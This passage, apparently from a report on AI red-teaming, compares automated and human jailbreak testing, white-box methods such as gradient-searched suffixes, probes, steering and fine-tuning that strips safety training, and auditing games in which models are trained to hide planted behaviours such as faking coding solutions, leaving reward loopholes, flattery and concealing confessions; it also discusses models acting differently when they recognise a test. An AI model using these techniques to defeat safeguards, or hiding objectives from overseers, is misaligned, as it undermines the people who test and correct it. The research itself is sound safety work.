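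The tester checks a sample of the flagged answers in each domain, then ranks the domains by how often the chatbot really fails and how much harm a failure could do. The domain with the most failures may not be the best place for an expert. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search succeeded every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, with a median of 13 queries. Its developers would learn very little from another attack on that system. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text to trust, the search succeeded only 47% of the time. An expert could learn more there, since nobody yet knows whether the other 53% of attacks failed because the defence is strong or because the search is weak.

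Developers should therefore repair the weak domains first, while the experts work on domains where harm would be severe but the software found few failures. If both groups chose domains by failure rate alone, they would work on the same ones.

**Near misses are worth picking out.** A near miss is an attack that failed but came close. The chatbot may have given part of an answer before refusing, or complied once in 20 reruns. In another kind, seen in tests of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, experts who kept trying got the model itself to give forbidden help, but a separate classifier identified the important jailbreaks. A person who receives such a case knows that only the classifier is left to defeat.

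Automated attackers also depend on attempts that partly succeed. Nasr and colleagues point out that a search with only pass-or-fail scores is close to random guessing, so they had a model grade each attempt from 1 to 10. Their other automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, made almost no progress at first against a defence called Data Sentinel. It then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into a full attack. A person might benefit from partial successes in the same way, but only if the tester records them as such instead of logging them as "failed".

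A program can rerun old jailbreaks and group new failures that use the same idea. In the privacy example, the expert needs to see only one or two of the requests that cited a family emergency, and the total number. OpenAI used outside red-teaming campaigns to confirm that later versions of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards resisted strategies that had worked before. It reports that the final version blocked all the verified, high-severity jailbreaks from those campaigns. Software could do much of this checking, which would leave experts more time for attacks that nobody has tried.

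People are best kept for cases that need judgement. Cybersecurity has many, because the same answer can help a company protect its software or help a criminal break into it. Advisers to OpenAI recommended that much authorised vulnerability research remain available when it concerns software the researcher owns, open-source code or a laboratory setting, and when the result is defensive, such as a test that a repair works. A judge model given only the answer may be unable to distinguish defensive from criminal use.

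People also have to check whether an automated success is real. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, their trained attacker learned to repeat a word many times. This raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text, but the higher score was not evidence of whether the defence worked. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand for such tricks. In the competition, the automatic scoring was sometimes wrong, and human judges ruled on appeals.

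Some cases that need judgement won't appear in the automated results. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives an example from tests of GPT-4o's speech, where the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A program that scored only the words of a reply would have missed this.

### Does the hand-off help?

The search failed on about nine of the 29 shared scenarios, and at least one person broke each of those nine. This is the best evidence for giving people the cases that software fails to break. But the competitors never saw the search's results. Its near misses might have helped them work faster, or led them to waste time on ideas that didn't work.

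In the Crucible data, users tried the same challenge both by hand and with automation in 187 cases, and succeeded in 63.1% of them. Users who only automated succeeded in 76.9% of 160 cases. The combined group probably did worse because people switched methods when the first one wasn't working, which gave that group more of the hard cases, but it could be that manual work added nothing. Mulla and colleagues recommend having people devise strategies and software try variations on them. The advice is reasonable, but their figures don't show that it works better than automation alone.

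Neither team compared testers who were given automated results with testers who weren't, so neither can say how much the results help. The main reason to hand them over is cost, since it makes little sense to pay an expert for an hour to rediscover a failure that a program found for a few cents.

The list could also narrow what the experts try. To prevent this, a company could have some of them work without the list for the first day. They would still duplicate some of the known failures, but their other finds would be ones the automated run had missed. People and models tend to find different failures, as the human-written questions in Perez and colleagues' experiment showed.

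### Human finds as seeds for automated tests

A jailbreak that a person finds can become a template for many more tests. For example, a program can keep the structure of the six-turn conversation that got the chatbot to reveal home addresses, and change the details. With 20 names, six kinds of private information and five languages, it would produce 600 conversations. If nearly all worked, the person would have found a universal jailbreak for private data. If only the English requests for addresses worked, the problem would be much narrower. The program can also leave out one turn at a time to find which parts of the conversation matter.

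People often find a whole category of attack, not just one example. OpenAI's testers found that "visual synonyms", harmless descriptions that produce much the same picture as a banned description, could get around an image generator's safeguards. A person had to think of this, but a language model can then list and try hundreds of possible synonyms.

Other researchers collect people's jailbreaking strategies from ordinary conversations with chatbots. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used two large collections of real chats. A language model read prompts that might be jailbreaks, matched the strategies in them to a list, and described any that weren't on it. Gautam and colleagues describe two other systems, AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer, that build a library of strategies for later attacks to use. If people find new strategies, a tester could add them to such a library so that the next automated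 run starts with them.

Zhu and colleagues used jailbreaks found by people to test whether a jailbroken model gives worse answers than usual, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. If the tax were high, a jailbreak that got past every safeguard might still be of little use to a criminal. Testing this by hand would have taken people far too long.

Zhu and colleagues took 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's reward programme, experts at the UK and US government institutes, and published research. Nineteen disguised the text with ciphers, and nine used other methods, such as role play. The researchers turned each jailbreak into a fixed template that a program could apply to any question. They then put multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly on biology, to five Claude models. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result,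 as a determined attacker would.

The loss was much smaller for the more capable models, partly because Opus models could read ciphers that Haiku couldn't. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score across the jailbreaks and benchmarks. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason for as long as possible. Scores fell more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions that mostly tested memory. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark that demanded the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that needed very little.

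Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a leading model's answers much worse. The result supports this for exam-style questions, but the conclusion is less certain for long practical tasks. In a preliminary test on one such task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. Experts who check jailbroken answers therefore still have to look for plausible nonsense, though they can expect to find less of it as models improve.

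The same experiments show how quickly a collection of jailbreaks found by people can go out of date. A tester who only replayed the 28 templates would have concluded that Anthropic's latest filter was very strong, although Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past it nearly every time.

OpenAI says it reproduces each jailbreak reported against GPT-5.6, fixes the weakness and tests again. The second test needs new variations as well as the original wording, because a fix may block the expert's exact conversation but not another built on the same idea. Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained model had a similar weakness.

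## White-box analysis and what black-box findings give it

Researchers need white-box access to see what happens inside a model when it answers a request it should refuse. Knowing this helps them stop a whole family of jailbreaks built on the same idea.

### Five white-box methods

| Method | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient search** | A forbidden request and the opening words of a compliant answer | A program changes a string of tokens step by step to make those words more likely | A string to add to the request |
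| **Probe** | Activations from two labelled groups of inputs | A small classifier learns to tell the groups apart | A score for any new input |
| **Sparse autoencoder** | Activations from a large amount of text | A second network learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few patterns | A list of the patterns active on a given input |
| **Steering** | An input, and a direction in the space of activations | The analyst adds or subtracts the direction while the model runs | An answer to compare with the usual one |
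| **Fine-tuning** | A small set of training examples | Further training shifts the weights | A changed model, which may show abilities that safety training had hidden |

Gradient search starts from a forbidden request *x* and the opening words *y* of an answer that complies with it. It looks for a string *s* that minimises the loss

*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

where *p* is the probability that the model begins its answer with *y*. If the string raises that probability from 0.1% to 50%, the loss falls from 6.9 to 0.7. A token can't change by a small amount, as a pixel can, so programs such as GCG use gradients to pick promising swaps and then try them on the model. A low loss guarantees only an agreeable opening, and a judge still has to read the rest of the answer.

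The simplest probe computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations at one point in the model, *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The numbers in *w* also define a direction, because moving *h* along *w* raises the score.

A sparse autoencoder approximates the same list of activations as

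*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern called a feature. Training pushes most of the *f* values to zero, so only a few features are active on any input. Analysts read the texts that activate a feature most and name it based on them, so the name is an interpretation and may not fit every case.

Steering replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction the analyst has found, perhaps with a probe. A positive α strengthens whatever *v* represents and a negative α suppresses it. If α is too large, the model writes nonsense.

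Fine-tuning tests the worst case by showing what a model could still do if its refusals disappeared. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training.

### Failures that ordinary outputs rarely reveal

Some failures almost never appear in a black-box test, even a large one. One example is a backdoor, which someone plants by tampering with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers. A run of 12,000 tests, each with 100 random words, would contain fewer than 1.2 million of these sequences and have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. The replies to tests without the trigger would look normal.

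Casper and colleagues suggest searching for such failures by disturbing the activations directly. The model represents ideas more abstractly in its activations than in the text, so a search may set off the behaviour without finding the trigger. They describe this as an active area of research. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove a model has no backdoor.

Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, so the model appears to lack it until someone finds the right prompt. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. A black-box tester can make the tests more realistic but can't look inside the model to check whether it still detects them.

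White-box methods can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent, which outputs alone rarely can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect answers and look for flattery. A white-box analyst can train a classifier to predict from the activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the chatbot would lack the information it needs to tailor its answers. But one classifier's failure wouldn't establish that, because a more complex one might succeed. If one did succeed, the analyst would still have to find out whether the chatbot uses the information.

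### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need white-box access even to systems the public can use only as black boxes. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thought of, and a developer who knows the tests can change the answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only final outputs can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. Black-box findings also give developers little help with repairs beyond training on the failures, which may not fix the cause.

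*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because a harmful answer undeniably comes from the system, whereas evidence from source code or training data is less conclusive. Black-box audits also cost less and expose fewer trade secrets.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that black-box access isn't always enough, for example to establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The paper proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor first decides how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept and then works out what further access the test requires. It suggests that auditors may not often need the whole training pipeline, partly because audits tailored to every detail of every system wouldn't scale.

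The access an auditor needs depends on the claim they want to support. Conversations in which the chatbot from the earlier examples gave out private phone numbers are enough to show that it does so. Arguing that no input will make it do so requires much more, and even white-box methods give only partial evidence.

Auditors don't need their own copy of the weights, which weakens the trade-secret objection to white-box access. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let an auditor run white-box tools on the developer's servers. They also describe secure rooms on the developer's premises, which they compare to the inspection of nuclear facilities. Building an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem.

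Another reason for generous access is that a bad actor might put in much more effort than a company's own testers, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Ten testers working full time for two weeks put in about 800 hours, which a thousand outsiders could exceed by spending one hour each. To compensate, the company plans to give its red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of them with looser thresholds. The paper also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

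*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies the same principle to an experiment. Red teamers have at least as much access and information as a novice attacker. They also learn the score of every submission and can pick the easiest requests, which a real attacker with a particular goal couldn't do. If the red team fails, an attacker without these advantages would probably have more trouble. A success is harder to interpret because nobody knows how much the advantages contributed. Shah and colleagues say testers can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

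### Whether altering a model predicts what prompts can do

Changing a model's weights gives a tester a bigger advantage than any of these. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks that change the weights can predict what an attacker could achieve by changing only the input.

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are forms of training meant to remove knowledge, in this case of biology that could be misused. They kept eight versions from each training run and added one that another team had released, for 65 models in total. They then tried five attacks that change only the input and six tampering attacks, which change the activations or weights. Two of the input attacks use gradients, so the comparison isn't purely between black-box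 and white-box methods.

The table shows scores on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would get about 25%. It covers the original model and the best version from four of the eight unlearning methods.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
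| Random misdirection for unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning was especially effective. The attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and a single step restored more than 25 percentage points on six of the eight methods. This little training is unlikely to have taught the models the subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge was probably still there. The last model in the table resisted better, but it often couldn't write fluently.

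For each of 65 models, Che and colleagues compared the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them. It did at least as well on 60 when compared with a private UK AI Security Institute input attack that part of the team could not access. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of the worst that prompts can do, though the exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. Nearly all the models are also snapshots from the same eight training runs, so the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests.

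A cautious estimate can also be far too high. On the model with representation rerouting, fine-tuning raised the score to 66%, but the best input attack reached only 28%. A developer who saw only the 66% would know that the model still had the knowledge, but not whether any prompt could elicit it. Fine-tuning is a more informative test when it recovers very little knowledge, since prompts then probably won't recover much either.

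Milder alterations (disturbing the activations, removing some of the weights, or fine-tuning on unrelated text) were better for prediction because their success rates tended to rise and fall with those of the input attacks. When Che and colleagues used four other attacks to predict how well the worst input attack on a model would succeed, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 if all four were input attacks and 0.83 if some were tampering attacks. Tampering attacks therefore added some information to the predictions, though most of it came from input attacks.

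The results for jailbreaks were less certain. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of one small Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. The success of tampering attacks did correlate well with that of Cascade, a company's private multi-turn attack. The pattern may not hold for larger models.

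### How a list of failures becomes an experiment

The analyst in the privacy example needed pairs of almost identical requests, and automated black-box runs produce many of them. An attacker model that revises its drafts, as PAIR does, produces a series of near-identical requests. The last one the target refused and the first one it answered make a natural pair.

The hand-off has five steps:

1. The tester collects pairs of similar inputs, one refused and one answered, and checks the answers by hand.
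2. The analyst runs both inputs through the model and records the activations at the same point, often the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
3. She averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other, or trains a probe to separate the groups.
4. She checks whether the resulting direction or probe also works on content domains and attack methods that she left out.
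5. She adds or removes the direction while the model runs, to see whether its refusals change, and repeats this with unrelated directions for comparison.

The tester's records matter in step 1. If a separate filter blocked the answer, the model may not have refused, and its activations won't explain the block. Or suppose the chatbot answers a request in four of 20 reruns and refuses in the other 16. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same each time, so they can't explain why the outcome varied. The analyst needs to use inputs with consistent outcomes or compare activations from while the model is writing.

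Step 4 is essential because a probe can separate almost any two small groups. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. With only 200 examples, a linear probe can usually separate them perfectly even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found anything.

### A worked example in two dimensions

The subtraction in step 3 is easier to follow with two activations instead of thousands. Suppose the first is low for requests about phone numbers and high for requests about home addresses. The second controls refusal, and the chatbot refuses whenever it is above 2.5. The analyst doesn't know this and has only the activations for three refused and three answered requests.

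| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Same topic in both groups** (phone numbers) | (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 3) | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 0) |
| **Different topics** (refused requests ask for addresses) | (7, 4), (8, 5), (9, 3) | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 0) |

In the first row, the averages are (2, 4) for the refused requests and (2, 1) for the answered ones. The difference is

*v* = (2, 4) − (2, 1) = (0, 3)

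The vector *v* points entirely along the second number, which controls refusal. To classify a new request, the analyst multiplies its activations by *v* and compares the result with the same product for the point halfway between the two averages. That point is (2, 2.5), so the threshold is 0 × 2 + 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. A request scores above 7.5 exactly when its second number is above 2.5, so the rule is right every time. *JailbreakLens* (2024) calls this kind of classifier a cluster probe, because it assigns a prompt to the group whose average is nearer.

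In the second row, the refused requests are about addresses and the answered ones about phone numbers. The averages are (8, 4) and (2, 1), so

*v* = (8, 4) − (2, 1) = (6, 3)

Two-thirds of the total now comes from the topic. The halfway value is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2.5 = 37.5. All six requests still fall on the correct side of it, so the analyst has no warning that anything is wrong.

The rule fails on new combinations. A jailbreak that gets the chatbot to reveal an address might have activations of (8, 1). Its score is 51, so the rule wrongly predicts a refusal. A phone-number request that the chatbot refuses might have activations of (2, 4). Its score is 24, so the rule wrongly predicts an answer. The rule would be wrong every time on a test set made up only of these two kinds of request.

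Steering might not reveal the mistake either. If the analyst adds the flawed direction (6, 3) to an answered phone-number request at (2, 1), the result is (8, 4), and the chatbot refuses. The (0, 3) part alone would have caused the refusal, and the (6, 0) part alone would have had no effect, but she could easily conclude that the whole direction represents refusal. To separate the two parts, she can compute a topic direction by subtracting refused phone-number requests from refused address requests, then check whether steering with it changes any refusals. Matching the topics in step 1 avoids the problem.

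### Probes that learned the wrong difference

Researchers have made the same mistake with real models. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes as earlier studies had, with malicious prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. They were then tested on malicious prompts from HarmBench, a dataset not used in training. Probes trained on one set of malicious questions detected between 0% and 7.5% of these prompts, and those trained on another detected between 10.5% and 30.5%.

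Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by rewriting the malicious prompts to keep their grammar but remove their harmful meaning. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had mostly learned the phrasing typical of the malicious datasets. They had also learned individual words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a computer process.

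A program that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original datasets. An analyst can run this check before looking at any activations. If word counts separate the refused inputs from the answered ones, a probe may be relying on the same differences in wording, and the analyst needs to match the pairs more closely.

These results show that such a comparison can't isolate an internal representation of harm, because the two groups also differed in style, but the models may still have one.

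Probes do better with more varied training data and a different measure. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat, repeatedly training probes on all but one and testing them on the one left out. They measured how often a malicious input scored higher than a harmless one, where 50% is chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached 81% on HarmBench. This measure doesn't depend on the cut-off for classifying an input as malicious, so a probe can do well on it and still misclassify most inputs if its cut-off doesn't suit the new data.

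David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, also improved their results by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the input, then reading the activations at the end of the instruction. The HarmBench score rose to 91%, and scores improved in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, though the average gain was smaller, at most about four points. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", with no meaning attached, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The instruction therefore seems to help by getting the model to sort its inputs, and David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harm itself.

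### What large sets of jailbreaks showed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came close to carrying out the whole hand-off from black-box attacks to white-box analysis. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to five open models. They report 10,800 attempts, which probably includes the 300 requests without an attack. A judge labelled each answer, and the researchers trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed. Every request appeared with many different attacks, so its topic couldn't easily explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed.

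The researchers needed many attempts because most attacks fail. On Llama-3.2-3B, the typical method worked on 2% of requests, or about six out of 300. The researchers trained the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would have been right half the time. On attack methods that appeared in the training data, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

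Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods, trained probes on nine, and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy on the omitted method was usually below 70%, and some probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training, where the probes transferred better. A probe trained on one family of jailbreaks therefore can't safely replace tests of another, even on the same model.

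Other studies help to explain why. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) compared successful and failed jailbreaks. The successful ones moved the activations further towards those of harmless prompts, especially on Llama models, as if they had made the request look innocent, but they didn't do so consistently on Gemma-7B. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) derived a direction for harmfulness in the activations and confirmed that adding it made a model refuse harmless questions. But the jailbreaks that reduced this direction most weren't clearly the most effective, so jailbreaks must also succeed in other ways.

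*HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately and found three patterns while the model was reading the prompt:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a well-known role play | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack, which presents the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Once the model began to answer, both signals returned strongly for DAN and PAIR, but too late to stop the answer. A monitor that reads activations while the model writes might therefore catch attacks that a probe on the prompt would miss.

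The worked example, in which a single number controlled refusal, is simpler than this. If an analyst pooled DAN and PAIR successes and subtracted their average from that of the refused requests, the result would mix two mechanisms and might describe neither. The black-box tester should therefore record which method produced each failure, so the analyst can analyze each method separately.

Kirch and colleagues also carried out step 5, using their probes to steer the models on 100 harmful requests that weren't disguised as jailbreaks. For a linear probe, they added or subtracted its direction. For a non-linear probe, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe predicted a success or a failure. They used only settings that left the models' scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, so that a refusal wouldn't simply reflect a damaged model.

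The non-linear probes worked better. Steering towards success nearly doubled the share of harmful requests that the model answered, and steering away from it reduced harmful answers more than a simple round of safety training on the same data. This is good evidence that the activations the probes identified can affect compliance, but weaker evidence about how any particular jailbreak works. To establish how one works, the researchers would have to take a successful jailbreak, undo only the change in activations it causes, and see whether the model refuses again.

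### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

White-box methods can also change the conditions of a behavioural test. Anthropic tests its models with an automated behavioural audit, which scores their conduct in many simulated situations. Claude models sometimes remark that a situation looks like a test, so good conduct in the audit might not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes an attempt to measure the difference.

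The researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which only one prompt indicated a test. In one pair, the first prompt told the model that it was being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second said that it was talking with a user. They recorded the activations for both prompts and subtracted one from the other, much as in the worked example. Four sets of prompts gave them four directions. They also made control directions from pairs on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

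They then reran the audit while subtracting one direction at a time at every layer of the model. They used a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 equals the average size of the activations in the middle layer. This was about the highest strength they could use before the answers began to deteriorate.

Only the direction from the testing-or-conversation pair had a clear effect. The model less often mentioned that it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The new rate was above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in cooperation with users' attempts at misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

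Anthropic also tried the directions on narrower tests. In three scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero. Sycophancy and cooperation with deceiving users also stayed near zero. Scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change significantly, even when the researchers suppressed directions for refusal instead. If the model had been hiding biology knowledge because it recognised a test, its scores should have risen.

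Anthropic gives two possible explanations for these results. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in the ordinary audit. Or a suspicion that a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, since a crude request for something harmful often does look like a test. In that case, the steering removed a clue that the model would still have in real use, and the ordinary audit may be accurate. The controls make it unlikely that the disturbance alone caused the increase, but they don't show which of the two explanations is right.

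The steering also didn't remove all recognition of tests. For the blackmail scenario, the researchers used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description mentioned a test. Steering lowered the rate of test-awareness, but it remained fairly high. This measure could overstate awareness, because one false alarm is enough to mark a transcript as test-aware. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, about 64% of transcripts would count as test-aware even if the model never suspected a test. But if the measure is roughly right, the near-zero rate of blackmail came from a model that often still recognised the test.

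The audit gave the researchers evidence that the direction affected behaviour, and the steering showed them which of the audit's scores might depend on recognising a test. Testers could now write more realistic misuse requests, taken from real conversations where possible, and see whether Opus 4.6, without any steering, complies with them more often.

### Comparing versions of a model

Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders to look for changes in Opus 4.6 during the later stages of training. It ran several saved versions of the model on the same evaluation prompts and training tasks, then read through the features whose activity had risen or fallen most.

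Most of the changes they describe fit what the training was meant to do. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty, and features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on tests of sycophancy. Features related to science-fiction AI became less active on scenarios such as the blackmail test, which may mean the model associated those scenarios less with fiction. The researchers found nothing especially concerning, although the same method had revealed a large increase in test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

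This comparison can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but it is weaker evidence than steering. The researchers chose which features to describe and inferred their meanings from examples. A feature can also become more active without affecting the answers. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across a wide range of evaluations. A black-box tester could check whether this affected the answers by sending the same few hundred ordinary questions to the earlier and later versions of the model and counting how often each brings up spiritual themes.

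## Black-box and white-box tools compared on models with planted behaviours

If a tester finds nothing wrong with a released model, nobody knows whether the model is sound or the tools missed something. This makes it hard to compare black-box tools with white-box ones. Researchers get around this with an auditing game, in which one group trains a behaviour into a model and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The organisers know the answer, so they can score every attempt.

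Most of the planted behaviours are hidden tendencies, such as a bias towards one country, that the model shows without being attacked. Finding them is a different task from getting past a refusal, so the best tool in these games may not be the best for finding jailbreaks. But the games show whether a tool's evidence helps an investigator decide what to ask next, which any hand-off between testers depends on.

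### From human teams to automated investigators

Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed the format in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the errors of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams of people investigated, and three found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, and Anthropic points out that people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

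Anthropic therefore built software agents that can play it many times. Its investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, a white-box method that tries to explain activations. It solved the same game in 13% of runs. A single agent tended to fixate on an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They found that the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to winning. They had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

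Another of Anthropic's agents works more like a broad black-box test, holding hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced.

A tool that works on one hidden objective may not work on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with 14 different behaviours and used them to compare 13 sets of tools.

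### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

| When the behaviour appears | Planted behaviours |
|---|---|
| **In most conversations** | Flattery; encouraging emotional attachment; self-promotion |
| **As a conversation goes on** | Becoming far more peppy; defending the dignity of inanimate objects |
| **On certain subjects** | Favouring Russia's interests; scepticism about AI regulation; invented citations on AI safety; withholding information that might help someone harm animals |
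| **In certain technical tasks** | Faking solutions to impossible coding problems; leaving loopholes in reward functions; hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data |
| **With certain users** | Giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback; agreeing with users who are wrong |

All the models in the main results started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. They then told the trained model that it was PRISM-4.

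Many of these models admitted the behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. Models that confess so easily would be a poor test of investigators, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on answers from which another model had removed the confession. The second method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and it made the models harder to audit.

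Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of hiding it gives four versions. The versions trained on documents and then fine-tuned on the edited answers were the easiest to audit, while those trained on conversations and then with KTO were the hardest.

### The investigator and its tools

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target over several turns and set the target's instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed up to ten possible behaviours, and a judge model checked whether any of them matched the planted one. This scoring is generous because one correct guess out of ten counts as a success, whereas a developer would have to check all ten.

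One of the 13 configurations had chat alone. In nine others, the investigator also had one of these tools:

| Tool | Kind | What the investigator receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Forced opening** | Black-box | An answer that begins with words the investigator chose |
| **User messages** | Black-box | Messages the target writes when it has to continue as the user |
| **Text completion** | Black-box | The target's continuation of plain text, outside the chat format |
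| **Petri transcripts** | Black-box | Summaries and full records of 50 earlier test conversations |
| **Steering** (two versions) | White-box | A normal answer beside one written with altered activations |
| **Sparse autoencoder** | White-box | The features active on 50 fixed prompts |
| **Logit lens** | White-box | The words that activations partway through the target would predict |
| **Activation oracle** | White-box | Another model's descriptions of the target's activations |

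The remaining three configurations used "scaffolded" versions of the first three tools. In these, the investigator can give a hint, and a helper model then writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns the target's responses to each.

These black-box tools don't read the target model's internals, but some need more control over the model than a public chat window allows. For example, a tester who can send only ordinary messages can't make a chatbot write the user's next message.

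### What each kind of tool added

Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for 896 runs per configuration.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 56 | 35.5% |
| Three scaffolded tools | All 56 | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | All 56 | 30.9% |
| None | Easiest to audit | 40.2% |
| White-box tools | Easiest to audit | 46.9% |

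The investigator succeeded about 200 more times with the best scaffolded tool than with chat alone, a lead of 22.5 percentage points. Each of the 14 behaviours contributes at most 7.1 points to the total score, so no single behaviour could have produced that lead. It is about what the investigator would gain by going from never finding three of the behaviours to always finding them.

The white-box gain of 6.7 points is less certain because the easiest group has only 14 models. A single model going from never solved to always solved would have raised the average by slightly more. The white-box tools didn't help on the hardest models.

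The black-box tools did better, which is surprising because the models had been trained not to confess. That training taught them to resist questions and forced openings but not to hide anything in their activations, so it should have favoured white-box tools.

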